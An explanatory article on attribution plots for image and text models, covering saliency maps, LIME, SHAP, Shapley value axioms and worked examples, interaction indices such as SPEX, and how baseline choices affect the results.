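# Pixel and word attribution plots: what highlighted image regions and text tokens show about a deep model

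## What is an attribution plot?

An attribution plot is a copy of a model's input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, in which colour shows how much each part contributed to one of the model's outputs. Each colour represents a number called an attribution. Attribution plots for images are usually called saliency maps or heat maps, though *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, lists half a dozen other names for much the same thing. Researchers draw these plots because a deep neural network computes its output from millions or billions of numerical weights, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them about why the network labelled one photograph "heron" and another "crane".

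### A photograph and a film review

SHAP is a software package for making attribution plots. One example in its documentation, *Explain ResNet50 using the Partition explainer*, uses a photograph of a wading bird. ResNet50 is an image classifier, which takes in pixels and gives a score to each of its classes. It scores "American egret" highest for this photograph. The plot lays coloured patches over the photograph. Each patch is a superpixel, a group of adjacent pixels that the software treats as one part of the image. A red patch raises the score for "American egret" and a blue patch lowers it. The red patches are on the bird's neck.

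Red can mark an empty area as well as an object. *Exploring SHAP explanations for image classification* quotes another SHAP example, a handwritten zero, in which the blank middle of the digit matters to the classification.

The text example is a review of a Mel Brooks comedy about homelessness. A text classifier, a small relative of the language model BERT, scores the review as positive or negative. It processes the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In SHAP's *text plot*, red tokens push the score towards "positive" and blue tokens push it towards "negative". The reddest word is "But", at +2.49, followed by "lovable" (+2.39) and "impressive" (+2.22). The bluest is "society", at −0.96. Some stretches have a single colour because the software scored them as one unit. For example, "Many of the jokes fall flat." gets −0.78 as a whole.

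These numbers are in logits, the raw scores a model gives a class before turning them into probabilities. For a two-way choice, a logit of 0 corresponds to 50 percent, and each further step above 0 adds less probability than the one before. The film review scores 3.63, or about 97 percent positive. With every token hidden, the same model gives a base value of −2.17, or about 10 percent. The red pieces sum to about 12.15 and the blue ones to about −6.35. Together they total 5.80, which is the difference between the base value and the review's score. This property is called completeness, and not every kind of attribution plot has it.

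The unit used for the model's output affects which words an attribution plot highlights most. SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification* explains the same model's output for one review of a science-fiction series twice, first as a probability (0.924) and then as a logit (2.50). In the probability plot, the word "good" has more than four times the attribution of any other piece. In the logit plot, "good" comes second, just behind the phrase "it is to good" and not far ahead of "as Babylon 5 is". The word "think" changes from a very faint red in the first plot to a faint blue in the second.

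A plot explains one output for one input, so readers need to know both to interpret it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a photograph of a Labrador with an acoustic guitar. The classifier's top three answers were "electric guitar" (probability 0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). The paper shows a separate map for each answer, and the map for "electric guitar" highlights the fretboard, which makes the mistake easier to understand. A single map of what the model responds to in the photograph would have been meaningless, because each map explains only one answer.

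A word's attribution depends on the input it appears in. The word "but" is red (+0.76) in the science-fiction review. In an action film review scored by the same model, it is deep blue (−1.74) where it introduces the complaint that nothing "really blows you away". Neither plot shows the effect of "but" in general.

### Removing parts or following gradients

Attribution methods fall into two broad families. Removal methods hide parts of the input, run the model again and compare the outputs. They don't require access to the model's insides, but they take many runs and need something to replace the hidden part, such as a grey patch or a mask token. Gradient methods use calculus to find how much the output would move if each pixel changed very slightly. This takes as little as one backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation used in training. A removal map therefore compares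 the photograph with a version that lacks the part, while a plain gradient map describes the effect of a tiny change to the photograph as it stands. Some methods combine the two by following gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

### From 2013 to language models

Researchers applied both approaches to deep image classifiers within weeks of each other. In November 2013 Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of an image and watched how the classifier's output changed. In December Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, published gradient maps for a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They noted that Baehrens and colleagues had applied a similar technique to simpler classifiers in 2010. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw class score because a class's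 probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Their maps showed the size of each gradient but not its sign, so a bright pixel meant that the score was sensitive to that pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the score.

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016. It greys out random sets of superpixels, or deletes random sets of words, and then fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model's responses near the original input. The plot colours each superpixel or word according to its weight. LIME's main appeal was that it works on any classifier, though explaining one prediction of a large image network took around ten minutes at the time.

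A year later, Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain an output as a base value plus one number for each part of the input. They then proved that only the Shapley values meet three conditions they considered desirable for these numbers. A part's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over all orders in which the parts could be added.

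Attribution plots covered text from the start, since LIME's first examples included newsgroup posts. According to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), researchers then turned for a while to attention maps, which show how strongly a network links one token to another, and treated them as natural explanations because they were visually appealing.

Large language models raised a more basic difficulty, because they write whole passages instead of choosing a class. An attribution plot might explain the logit of one token, the probability of a whole answer, or whether the answer is correct, and it might colour tokens, sentences or entire retrieved documents. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls large language models the most active open area in the field.

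*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that is translating an English sentence into French, has written "Le chien est", and now produces "noir". One map for "noir" concentrates on the English word "black". But the French words already written also help to predict "noir", and a map that counts them looks different, although the method is the same. Whether to count them depends on whether the reader wants to explain the next token given everything so far or the translation given the prompt. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) is more skeptical of attribution for language models, which it regards as an adaptation of tools better suited to tables of data.

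### Four claims in one red patch

A viewer who sees red on the egret's neck may come away believing any of the following:

1. The output would change if someone removed that region.
2. The model used the region.
3. The model used it for the reason a person would.
4. The model is right to use it.

Each goes further than the one before, and a plot gives no sign of where to stop.

Anyone who can run the model can check whether removing part of the input changes the output. SHAP's documentation does this with the sentence "I like this movie.", which scores 5.16 for "positive". The score drops to 0.60 when mask tokens replace "like" and "this".

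A model often uses the words or image regions that an attribution plot highlights, but a plot made by hiding parts of the input can miss some that the model uses and highlight others that it doesn't. If a review calls a film both "lovable" and "impressive", and either word alone is enough to determine the model's verdict, hiding one of them may change nothing even though the model uses both. A photograph with a grey hole in it is an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because of the hole itself rather than what it covers.

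People supply the reasons themselves, usually without noticing. The red patches on the egret show only that the neck region matters, but according to SHAP's page, the "bump" over the bird's neck causes the classification. That region also includes the colour and texture of the feathers and the edge where neck meets background. In the film review, "But" comes just after "Many of the jokes fall flat.", so a reader of English will assume that it scores +2.49 because it sets the complaint aside. That may be so, but the same calculation gave "society" −0.96, and no similar explanation comes to mind for that score.

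Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, found a case where the gap is measurable. They studied text classifiers built in two stages, in which a selector highlights some words and a predictor then sees only those words. They trained a separate network to guess the classifier's decision from the pattern of highlighting alone. On film reviews, where chance gives 50 percent, it guessed correctly 69 percent of the time for one classifier and 54 percent for another. The selector may therefore be making the decision and passing it to the predictor through the positions of the highlights, while a viewer takes the highlighted words for the evidence. The experiment shows that the design allows this, but does not prove that the predictor uses the positions this way.

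Judging whether a model is right to use something requires knowledge of the world as well as the model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94 percent of the posts held back for testing. LIME highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. The classifier relied on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Its accuracy was 57.3 percent on web pages about the two subjects. A version trained without many of these cues reached 69.0 percent on those pages, although it did worse on the newsgroup test.

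### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An attribution plot is faithful to the extent that its colours match what the output depends on. Its plausibility leads viewers to believe that the model has human reasons and that those reasons are good.

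A faithful plot can look absurd. Any faithful map of the newsgroup classifier has to highlight "Posting", because the classifier relies on that word. A map that showed only words like "God" and "church" would look more pleasing but be less accurate. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu's definition of a faithful explanation as one that describes how the model decides, as distinct from the correct argument for the task.

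Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst kind, and give the example of a judge who relies on a model's forecast of reoffending. They also describe an imaginary system that colours random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system than without it, because the sensible-looking maps would accompany correct answers, but every map would be unfaithful by construction. Good results for users therefore don't prove that a map is faithful. A user's approval doesn't prove it either, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge a map's faithfulness by eye would not need the map.

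Software tutorials still judge maps by eye. In *keras image classifiers*, part of the documentation for ELI5, another explanation package, a network labels a photograph "bull mastiff" with 81 percent probability. A map drawn to see where the model "looked" highlights the dog, and the tutorial adds, "Makes sense!" This shows that the map is plausible, but not that it is faithful to what the network used. In Molnar's chapter, a network labels a photograph of a dog beside a book "greyhound". Two gradient-based maps highlight the dog and some areas around the book, while a map from the method Grad-CAM highlights only the book area. Most people would reject the Grad-CAM map. It could be unfaithful, but the network could also have really relied on the book area. Inspecting the photograph can't settle the question, because nobody has a record of what the network relied on to compare with the map.

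Jacovi and Goldberg would rather measure faithfulness by degree, for a given model, task and kind of input, than give up on faithful explanation. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong somewhere, and finding one counterexample after another proves little. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions.

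## How does the Shapley value divide a prediction among pixels or words?

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how a group might divide what its members earn by working together. Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1951. To apply it to a model, researchers treat the parts of the input as the group's members and the model's output as their earnings.

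*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives the example of a black-and-white picture cut into four superpixels. Each superpixel is either kept or turned black, which gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the picture. The kept superpixels form a coalition, and the value function v gives the model's output for each coalition. For example, v({2, 3}) is the output when superpixels 2 and 3 are kept and the other two are turned black. The same method works for text, with words or tokens as the parts. Turning a superpixel black is only one way to remove it, and the choice can affect the outputs. Once the 16 outputs are known, the Shapley values can be calculated from them without the picture or the model.

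### The formula and its weights

Suppose that S is a coalition without part i. Putting i back changes the output by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The Shapley value of i, written φᵢ, is a weighted average of this change over every coalition S that lacks i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of parts, |S| is the number of parts in S, and n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n (with 0! = 1).

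The weights come from the fact that the Shapley value is an average over orders. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes removing every part, putting the parts back one at a time in random order, and recording how much the output changes when part i returns. Of the n! possible orders, |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! have exactly the members of S before i, because the parts before i can be arranged in |S|! ways and those after it in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. This count is the numerator of the weight.

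With four superpixels there are 24 orders. Superpixel 1 comes first in six of them, so its effect on the all-black picture has a weight of 6/24, or one quarter. It comes last in six others, so its effect on the otherwise complete picture has the same weight. The six coalitions in between get one twelfth each. In general, every size of coalition gets the same total weight, however many coalitions of that size there are. In a picture with 100 superpixels, the all-black version has a weight of 1/100, while about 5 × 10²⁸ half-finished versions share another 1/100. Each nearly empty or nearly complete picture therefore has far more influence than each half-finished one.

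### Two symptoms and two words

Lundberg and Lee illustrate the calculation with an imaginary sickness score. It is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For the patient with both, there are two orders to average:

| Order | Change from fever | Change from cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | +5 | −3 |
| Cough, then fever | −3 | +5 |
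| Average | +1 | +1 |

Each symptom gets (5 − 3)/2 = 1, and the two values add up to the score of 2. An attribution plot would colour both symptoms red. Yet if this patient's fever went away, the score would rise from 2 to 5. A red patch can therefore mark a part whose removal would raise the output, because the Shapley value also includes the part's effect when other parts are missing.

Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the credit for the output of a simple rule among its inputs. The most common answer agreed much better with the Shapley values than with the attributions from LIME or DeepLIFT, another attribution method. The comparison assumes that people who understand the rule will also divide the credit correctly, so it supports the plausibility of Shapley values more than their faithfulness.

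Suppose a sentiment model gives an empty text a score of 0, "not" alone −1, "good" alone +2, and "not good" −2. Adding "not" first changes the score by −1, and adding it after "good" changes the score by −4, so its Shapley value is the average, −2.5. Adding "good" first changes the score by +2, and adding it after "not" changes the score by −1, so its Shapley value is +0.5. The two values add up to −2, the difference between the scores for "not good" and the empty text.

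But a reader can't tell from the plot how the words work together. A simpler model might score "not" −2.5 and "good" +0.5 wherever they occur and add the numbers. Its plot for "not good" would be identical, although "not" would have no effect on what "good" contributes. In the original model, the words contribute −1 and +2 separately, for a sum of +1, but the phrase scores −2. The difference of −3 is the interaction between the words. The Shapley value gives each word half of it, lowering "not" from −1 to −2.5 and "good" from +2 to +0.5. In the sickness score, the interaction is 2 − 5 − 5 = −8, so each symptom's value drops by 4, from 5 to 1.

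### Why these shares and no others

Shapley did not start from the formula. He started from properties that a fair division ought to have (axioms), and proved that only one rule has them all. In their usual modern form there are four:

- Efficiency: this is game theory's name for completeness.
- Symmetry: two parts get equal shares if adding either one to any coalition without them has the same effect.
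- Null player: a part that never changes the output gets zero.
- Additivity: if a value function is the sum of two others, each part's share is the sum of its shares in those two. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) states this for models: the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations.

Lundberg and Lee's other test story illustrates three of these. Three men score 5, 4 and 0, and together win a number of dollars equal to their highest score. The man who scored 0 never changes the highest score, so he gets nothing. The other two split the first 4 dollars equally, because either could have won them alone, and the top scorer keeps the last dollar, so they get 3 and 2 dollars.

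*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) presents a proof of uniqueness that begins with simple games in which the output is 1 if every member of some group is present and 0 otherwise. The axioms require that parts outside the group get zero and that the members share the 1 equally. Every value function is a weighted sum of these games, so additivity determines its attributions too. For "not good", the sum is −1 times the game for "not", +2 times the game for "good" and −3 times the game for the pair. The first two weights are the words' separate effects, and the third is their interaction, which the axioms require to be split equally between them.

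Other rules are possible if one of the axioms is dropped. The Banzhaf value, for example, weights every coalition equally but doesn't satisfy efficiency. If an output is 1 when three parts are all present and 0 otherwise, the Shapley value gives each part 1/3, while the Banzhaf value gives each part 1/4 and leaves a quarter of the output unexplained. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) covers both values.

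Lundberg and Lee justify SHAP with three conditions instead of Shapley's four. Local accuracy is the same as completeness. Missingness means that a part already absent from the input gets zero attribution. Consistency means that if a part's effect is at least as large in one model as in another for every coalition, its attribution in the first model must be at least as large too. Their argument relies on a 1985 theorem by H. Peyton Young, which also requires symmetry, but Lundberg and Lee held that consistency already implies symmetry.

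SHAP's three conditions do not single out the Shapley value, as van Batenburg showed in a bachelor's thesis. A rule that adds the parts in one fixed order, and credits each with the change in output when it is added, also meets all three. If two interchangeable parts produce an output of 3 together, 1 when either is alone and 0 when both are absent, this rule gives one part 2 and the other 1, while the Shapley value gives each 1.5. Van Batenburg repaired the theorem by restoring symmetry as a fourth condition and applying symmetry and consistency only to parts present in the input. With these changes, only the Shapley value meets the conditions, so the error was in SHAP's published justification, not its choice of rule.

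*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the axioms match intuition for models that add up their inputs but not for models that multiply them. If a model multiplies d independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets 1/d of the output, whatever its value. Averaging over any one missing input makes the product zero, so the whole output is a single interaction among all the inputs, and the Shapley value splits it evenly. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) questions whether axioms are a strong justification and describes two wider families of rules. The Weber set allows some orders of adding inputs to count more than others, and the Harsanyi set allows the inputs in a group to divide their interaction unequally.

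### One answer for each value function

All of these theorems assume that the value function v has already been chosen. Lundberg and Lee state that their result holds only for a given way of turning a coalition into a model input. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) notes that different definitions of a coalition's value yield different explanations. Each explanation is the unique set of Shapley values for its definition.

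Sundararajan and Najmi show how much Shapley values can depend on the way v handles missing inputs. Their example model squares an input y and ignores an input x. The case to explain has x = 5 and y = 5, so the output is 25. The other cases in the data have much smaller values, and their average output is 2.5. Suppose v(S) is the average output over all the cases that match this one on the inputs in S. Only this case has x = 5, so fixing x alone raises the average from about 2.5 to 25, exactly as fixing y does. Each input therefore gets half of the increase, about 11.25. If v(S) is instead the model's output with a fixed substitute for each missing input, x gets zero. In a discrimination audit, an attribution like the 11.25 for x could lead to the false conclusion that a model uses a feature it ignores.

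The null player axiom holds in both calculations, because x affects v in the first one. The axioms give guarantees about v, but readers usually want to know about the model. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that, because there are many possible value functions, the uniqueness result is "meaningless" as a reason to prefer any one version. This is a fair criticism of how the method is promoted, but once v is chosen, the theorem still rules out other ways of dividing the credit.

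The choice of output is also part of v, which is why the science-fiction review had different plots for its probability and its logit. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found similar disagreements, over signs and the most important feature, when they also explained a simple statistical model's final accept-or-reject decision.

### Giving interactions their own numbers

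Instead of splitting the −3 between "not" and "good", an explanation can report it separately. For a pair, the interaction is v(both) − v(one) − v(other) + v(neither). For a larger group S, the same idea gives an alternating sum over all the smaller groups T inside it:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "He is a green hand." Neither "green" nor "hand" means "beginner", but together they do, and the interaction I({green, hand}) measures the effect of having both. For every possible masking, the base value plus the interactions of all groups of unmasked words, single words included, equals the model's output. Qin and colleagues treat this as a guarantee of faithfulness, which seems too strong. A text of n words has 2ⁿ maskings, and the formula produces 2ⁿ numbers to match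 them, so the match would be perfect for any function.

A list of 2ⁿ numbers is also no use as an explanation, since 20 words already give more than a million. Interaction indices shorten the list by reporting only groups up to a chosen size, such as pairs, and assigning the effects of larger groups to smaller ones. They differ in how they do this. Suppose, in another invented example, that three words have no effect except all together, when they add 6 to the output. If the list stops at pairs, three common indices report the following:

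| Index | Each word | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Faithful Shapley | −1 | 3 | 6 |

The Shapley interaction index applies the Shapley idea separately to words and to pairs, so it counts the same effect more than once. The Shapley–Taylor index assigns every effect above the size limit to the largest groups on the list. *TT-FSI* (2026) favours the Faithful Shapley index, whose numbers best reproduce the outputs for masked inputs under Shapley-style weights. "Faithful" here refers only to how closely a short list matches v, a narrower sense than elsewhere in the field. The −1 for each word is a correction that improves this match, even though no word in the example has a negative effect.

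### Finding interactions in language models

Until recently, methods for computing these indices could handle only about 20 parts, the length of a short sentence. In February 2025, Kang, Butler and colleagues raised the limit to about 1,000 in *SPEX*. SPEX assumes that most interactions are close to zero and searches for the few large ones. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also found that only a small fraction of interactions have relatively large magnitudes. SPEX hides sets of words chosen using an error-correcting code, the kind that lets a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal. A decoding algorithm then works out which words interact from how the outputs change, without testing every combination.

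Kang and colleagues use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example. Methods that assign one number to each word give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, which looks absurd because both words are usually negative. SPEX represents the double negative as an interaction between the two words.

To compare methods, they used each explanation to predict the model's output for 10,000 random maskings of each text. On film reviews and two question-answering datasets, SPEX reconstructed the outputs up to 20 percent better than methods that give each word one number. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues report in *ProxySPEX* (2025) that the Shapley values from SHAP had an R² below zero on this test, meaning that guessing the average output every time would have been more accurate. The sickness score shows how this can happen. Its attributions of 1 and 1 predict a score of 1 for a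 patient with only a fever, when the true score is 5, and over the four possible patients R² is about −0.78. These are still correct Shapley values, which divide up one output exactly but can predict the others poorly.

Interactions can also suggest why a model made a mistake. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a version of the trolley problem in which the runaway trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. The model had to judge the statement "You should not pull the lever" true or false, and it wrongly chose "false" 92.1 percent of the time. SHAP gave the most negative attributions to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". That combination is typical of the famous version of the puzzle, so the model may have been answering that version instead.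 The interaction is a more useful clue than the two separate attributions, but Kang and colleagues did not test this explanation, for instance by rewording the puzzle to avoid the combination.

In a photograph of a dog with a basketball, SPEX found a positive interaction between the dog and the ball for the answer "A dog playing with a basketball." This means only that the two regions raise the score for that answer by more together than separately, though Kang and colleagues take it to suggest that the model understands the dog to be playing with the ball. SPEX also found negative interactions between different parts of the dog, which indicate redundancy, since one part is nearly enough to identify the dog.

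This takes many runs of the model, about 20,000 for SPEX with 100 parts. Butler and colleagues cut the number roughly tenfold with ProxySPEX, which relies on a pattern among large interactions. When three words interact strongly, for example, the pairs among them usually do too. More than 80 percent of the smaller groups they checked fitted this pattern. ProxySPEX trains a set of decision trees to predict the language model's outputs on masked texts, then reads the interactions off the trees. The trees did worse in simulations without this pattern, and if they predict the model's outputs badly, their interactions may not be the model's. Butler and colleagues also acknowledge that interactions are harder for people to understand than one number per word.

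Thies and colleagues improved on this in May 2026 with ProxySHAP, which extracts interactions from the trees much faster and can correct for the trees' errors. It had lower error than ProxySPEX and an older regression method on a benchmark of 54 datasets. For SigLIP-2, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, 2,048 runs were enough to map links between words and image patches. The correction helps mainly with fewer than about 30 parts. With more parts or larger groups, it can add more noise than it removes unless the number of runs is very large.

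Some of the interactions these methods look for may be unstable. Qin and colleagues studied 50 open language models on multiple-choice questions and made trivial changes to the prompt. For a question about which of four animals does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" turned a correct reply into a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" changed only from 0.62 to 0.61, but the one among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Even in examples where the reply stayed the same, 60 to 80 percent of the large interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half, and interactions among larger groups of words were the least stable.

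Qin and colleagues attribute this to hidden instability in the models, which probably explains some of it. But the alternating sum for four words combines 16 outputs, so small changes in each can add up to a large change in the result. For this reason, Kang and colleagues avoided computing such sums directly and used a different set of coefficients that does not amplify noise. A sign change in a four-word interaction could therefore come from the model, the arithmetic, or both.

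## What does it mean to remove a pixel or a word?

A Shapley value depends on the model's output when parts of the input are missing, but few models can run with parts missing. Convolutional image classifiers such as ResNet50, for example, slide small filters across the whole picture and need a value for every pixel. Removing a part therefore means replacing it with something else, called the baseline. The baseline is part of the value function, so changing it can change the plot.

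### What fills the gap

The simplest baseline for an image is a flat colour, usually black or the average colour of the training images. LIME, as Lundberg and Lee describe it, fills each hidden superpixel with an average of neighbouring pixels. A blurred copy keeps the region's rough colours and shapes, so the plot can show only the effect of the detail that blurring removes. Inpainting uses a second model to fill the gap with something realistic. This avoids an obvious hole, but the second model may restore what the researcher wanted to remove. If the researcher removes an egret's neck, for example, the model will probably paint in a new one. A researcher can also paste in the same region from many other images, run the classifier on each combination and average the outputs.

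Vision transformers allow something closer to real removal. These networks cut a picture into square patches and turn each patch into a token that records the patch's position. Attention combines whatever tokens are present, so the network can run on an incomplete set. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) drop the tokens of the hidden patches. One can also keep those tokens and block attention to them.

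Deleting a word from a sentence moves every later word to a new position, and what remains may be fluent text with another meaning. For example, "not good" without "not" is praise. Replacing the word with a padding token, which software adds to short texts to make them equal in length, keeps the positions intact, but models aren't normally trained to treat padding in mid-sentence as a missing word. A mask token suits models of the BERT family better, because they are trained to predict the words it replaces. Researchers can also use a language model to fill the gap with plausible words and average the classifier's outputs over them. The plot then compares each word with its likely alternatives.

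Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) warn in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that realistic replacements are often complex and can introduce artifacts of their own.

### How SHAP arrives at a single baseline

Lundberg and Lee did not start from a grey patch. They defined the value of a coalition as an average and then simplified it twice. Write f for the model, z for an input, z_S for the parts in the coalition and z_R for the rest:

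1. Conditional expectation: v(S) = E[f(z) | z_S]
2. Independent parts: v(S) ≈ the average of f(z_S, z_R) over all z_R in the data
3. A single reference input: v(S) ≈ f(z_S, average of z_R)

The conditional expectation is the model's average output over all inputs that share the kept parts. For the egret with its neck hidden, the average is over every photograph identical to this one outside the neck, weighted by how likely each is. Computing it requires no assumptions about the model, but it does require knowing how the data are distributed, which nobody knows for photographs.

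If the parts are independent, the kept parts carry no information about the missing ones, so the replacements can come from any image. Pixels in a photograph are not independent, since a pixel's neighbours nearly determine its colour. Replacing some of them with pixels from another image may therefore leave the model scoring an unrealistic picture, such as an egret with a strip of lorry across its neck.

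The last step averages the replacements before running the model, so each coalition takes only one run. This assumes the model is linear, meaning that its output for an average input equals the average of its outputs. Deep networks are not linear. For example, if a model squares an input that is −1 half the time and +1 the other half, its average output is 1, but its output for the average input is 0.

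Filling a patch with the average colour therefore approximates the conditional expectation only under two assumptions, and both fail for images. Filling it with black has even less support. Jain and colleagues say black is popular because inputs near zero are thought to be neutral for a simple model. They add that the choice is still arbitrary when only part of the image is black or when the network adds constants to its calculations.

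### True to the data or true to the model

The first two definitions can disagree about whether a model uses an input at all, as in Sundararajan and Najmi's example with the ignored input. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a simpler case. A model receives two inputs, A and B, and simply outputs A. In the data, B always equals A, and each is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1), the value functions are:

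| Inputs kept | Conditional expectation | Independent replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

With conditional expectation, A raises the value by 0.5 if it comes first and by nothing if it comes after B, so its Shapley value is 0.25. B also gets 0.25, because knowing that B is 1 is enough to know that A is 1. With independent replacement, B never changes the value and gets 0, while A gets 0.5. Both pairs add up to 0.5, the output minus the base value, so completeness can't be used to choose between the two methods.

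Researchers often describe this as a choice between being "true to the data" and "true to the model". For example, a second model that outputs B instead of A agrees with the first on every case in the data. Conditional expectation gives both models the same attributions, 0.25 and 0.25. Independent replacement gives all the attribution to A in the first model and to B in the second. This difference appears only because the method runs the models on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data.

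Janzing and colleagues defend independent replacement on causal grounds. Setting B to 1 does not change A, even though observing that B is 1 gives information about A. They argue that an attribution should describe the effect of setting the model's inputs, and that this effect does not depend on how the things those inputs represent affect one another in the world. On this view, Lundberg and Lee were wrong to define SHAP by the conditional expectation. The independent replacement they used as an approximation is the right definition, so better estimates of the conditional expectation would make SHAP worse.

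The argument against independent replacement is that its attributions depend on how a model treats inputs it never learned to handle. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) imagine a classifier that tends to answer "dog" for any picture with many random black pixels. That tendency would affect the attributions for a real dog. This dependence also lets a dishonest developer hide a bias. Yeh and colleagues cite an attack in which Dylan Slack and colleagues altered a model only on unrealistic inputs. Its decisions on real cases stayed biased, but its Shapley values made it look fair.

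Conditional expectation is hard to estimate in practice, especially for images. The obvious method is to average the model's output over matching cases in the dataset, as in Sundararajan and Najmi's example. But if every value in an image is unique in the dataset, keeping even one part leaves only the image itself as a match. The output is then the same for every coalition except the empty one, so every part gets an equal share and the plot is one uniform colour. Yeh and colleagues prove that a second network, trained to predict the first one's output from partly hidden inputs, reproduces the same averages if it fits the dataset as well as possible. Sampling realistic completions is an alternative, but it takes around 10 to 100 runs per coalition. Yeh and colleagues also found that someone can manipulate conditional attributions too, by changing the model where data are rare.

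They propose a value function that accounts for both the model's output and the probability of the altered input. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead counts the effects that inputs have on one another in the world. If B causes A, setting B to 1 also makes A equal to 1, and B's attribution is 0.25. If A causes B, B's attribution is 0. This is useful for a table of medical measurements. Pixels do not cause one another, since the scene in front of the camera determines them all, so for photographs the causal version gives the same answer as independent replacement.

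Janzing and colleagues have the better argument about what a model uses, because a definition of use must distinguish a model that reads A from one that reads B. Conditional attributions are better suited to showing which parts of the input carry the information behind the output. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a lending model's decisions can be inferred from an applicant's ethnicity, even if the model never receives it directly.

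### Why dark pixels can get no credit

A part that already looks like the baseline cannot earn an attribution. Replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing in any coalition, so its Shapley value is zero. The same happens with integrated gradients, a method that follows the model's gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the real input. Its attribution for pixel i is

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × the average gradient for pixel i along the path

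where xᵢ is the pixel's value and xᵢ′ is the baseline's. If the two are equal, the first factor is zero, however strongly the model responds to that pixel.

With a black baseline, the plot would leave a black beetle blank even if the classifier recognised it by its colour. A white baseline has the same problem with white objects, and a grey one with grey objects. The problem also affects the model that outputs A. For the input (0, 0) and a baseline of zero, A gets no credit, although the output is 0 only because A is 0. Independent replacement gives A −0.5, because the output averages 0.5 when A is replaced. For the same reason, the blank middle of a handwritten zero can show up in a plot only if the replacement puts some ink there.

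The choice of baseline colour has a large effect. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps with eight baseline colours and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For a ResNet-50, the maps agreed with one another barely more than random maps would. For a vision transformer with dropped patches, the maps were identical, but only because dropping a patch involves no colour, so their agreement is not evidence that they are faithful.

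### When the model responds to the mask

A network processes a blacked-out patch as part of the image. Jain and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on photographs with patches of 16 by 16 pixels blacked out. With parts of a flatworm hidden, the network's predictions included "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". With a random half of each photograph hidden, its predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers hid the least relevant patches first, and with a quarter of the picture hidden they were largely unrelated to the subject. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias. A vision transformer, with patches dropped from its input instead of blacked out, kept its original prediction for much longer as patches were removed, and its mistakes were closer to the truth, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm.

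Most coalitions in a Shapley calculation are images with some regions hidden, so a region can get a high attribution because hiding it makes the image look like a crossword.

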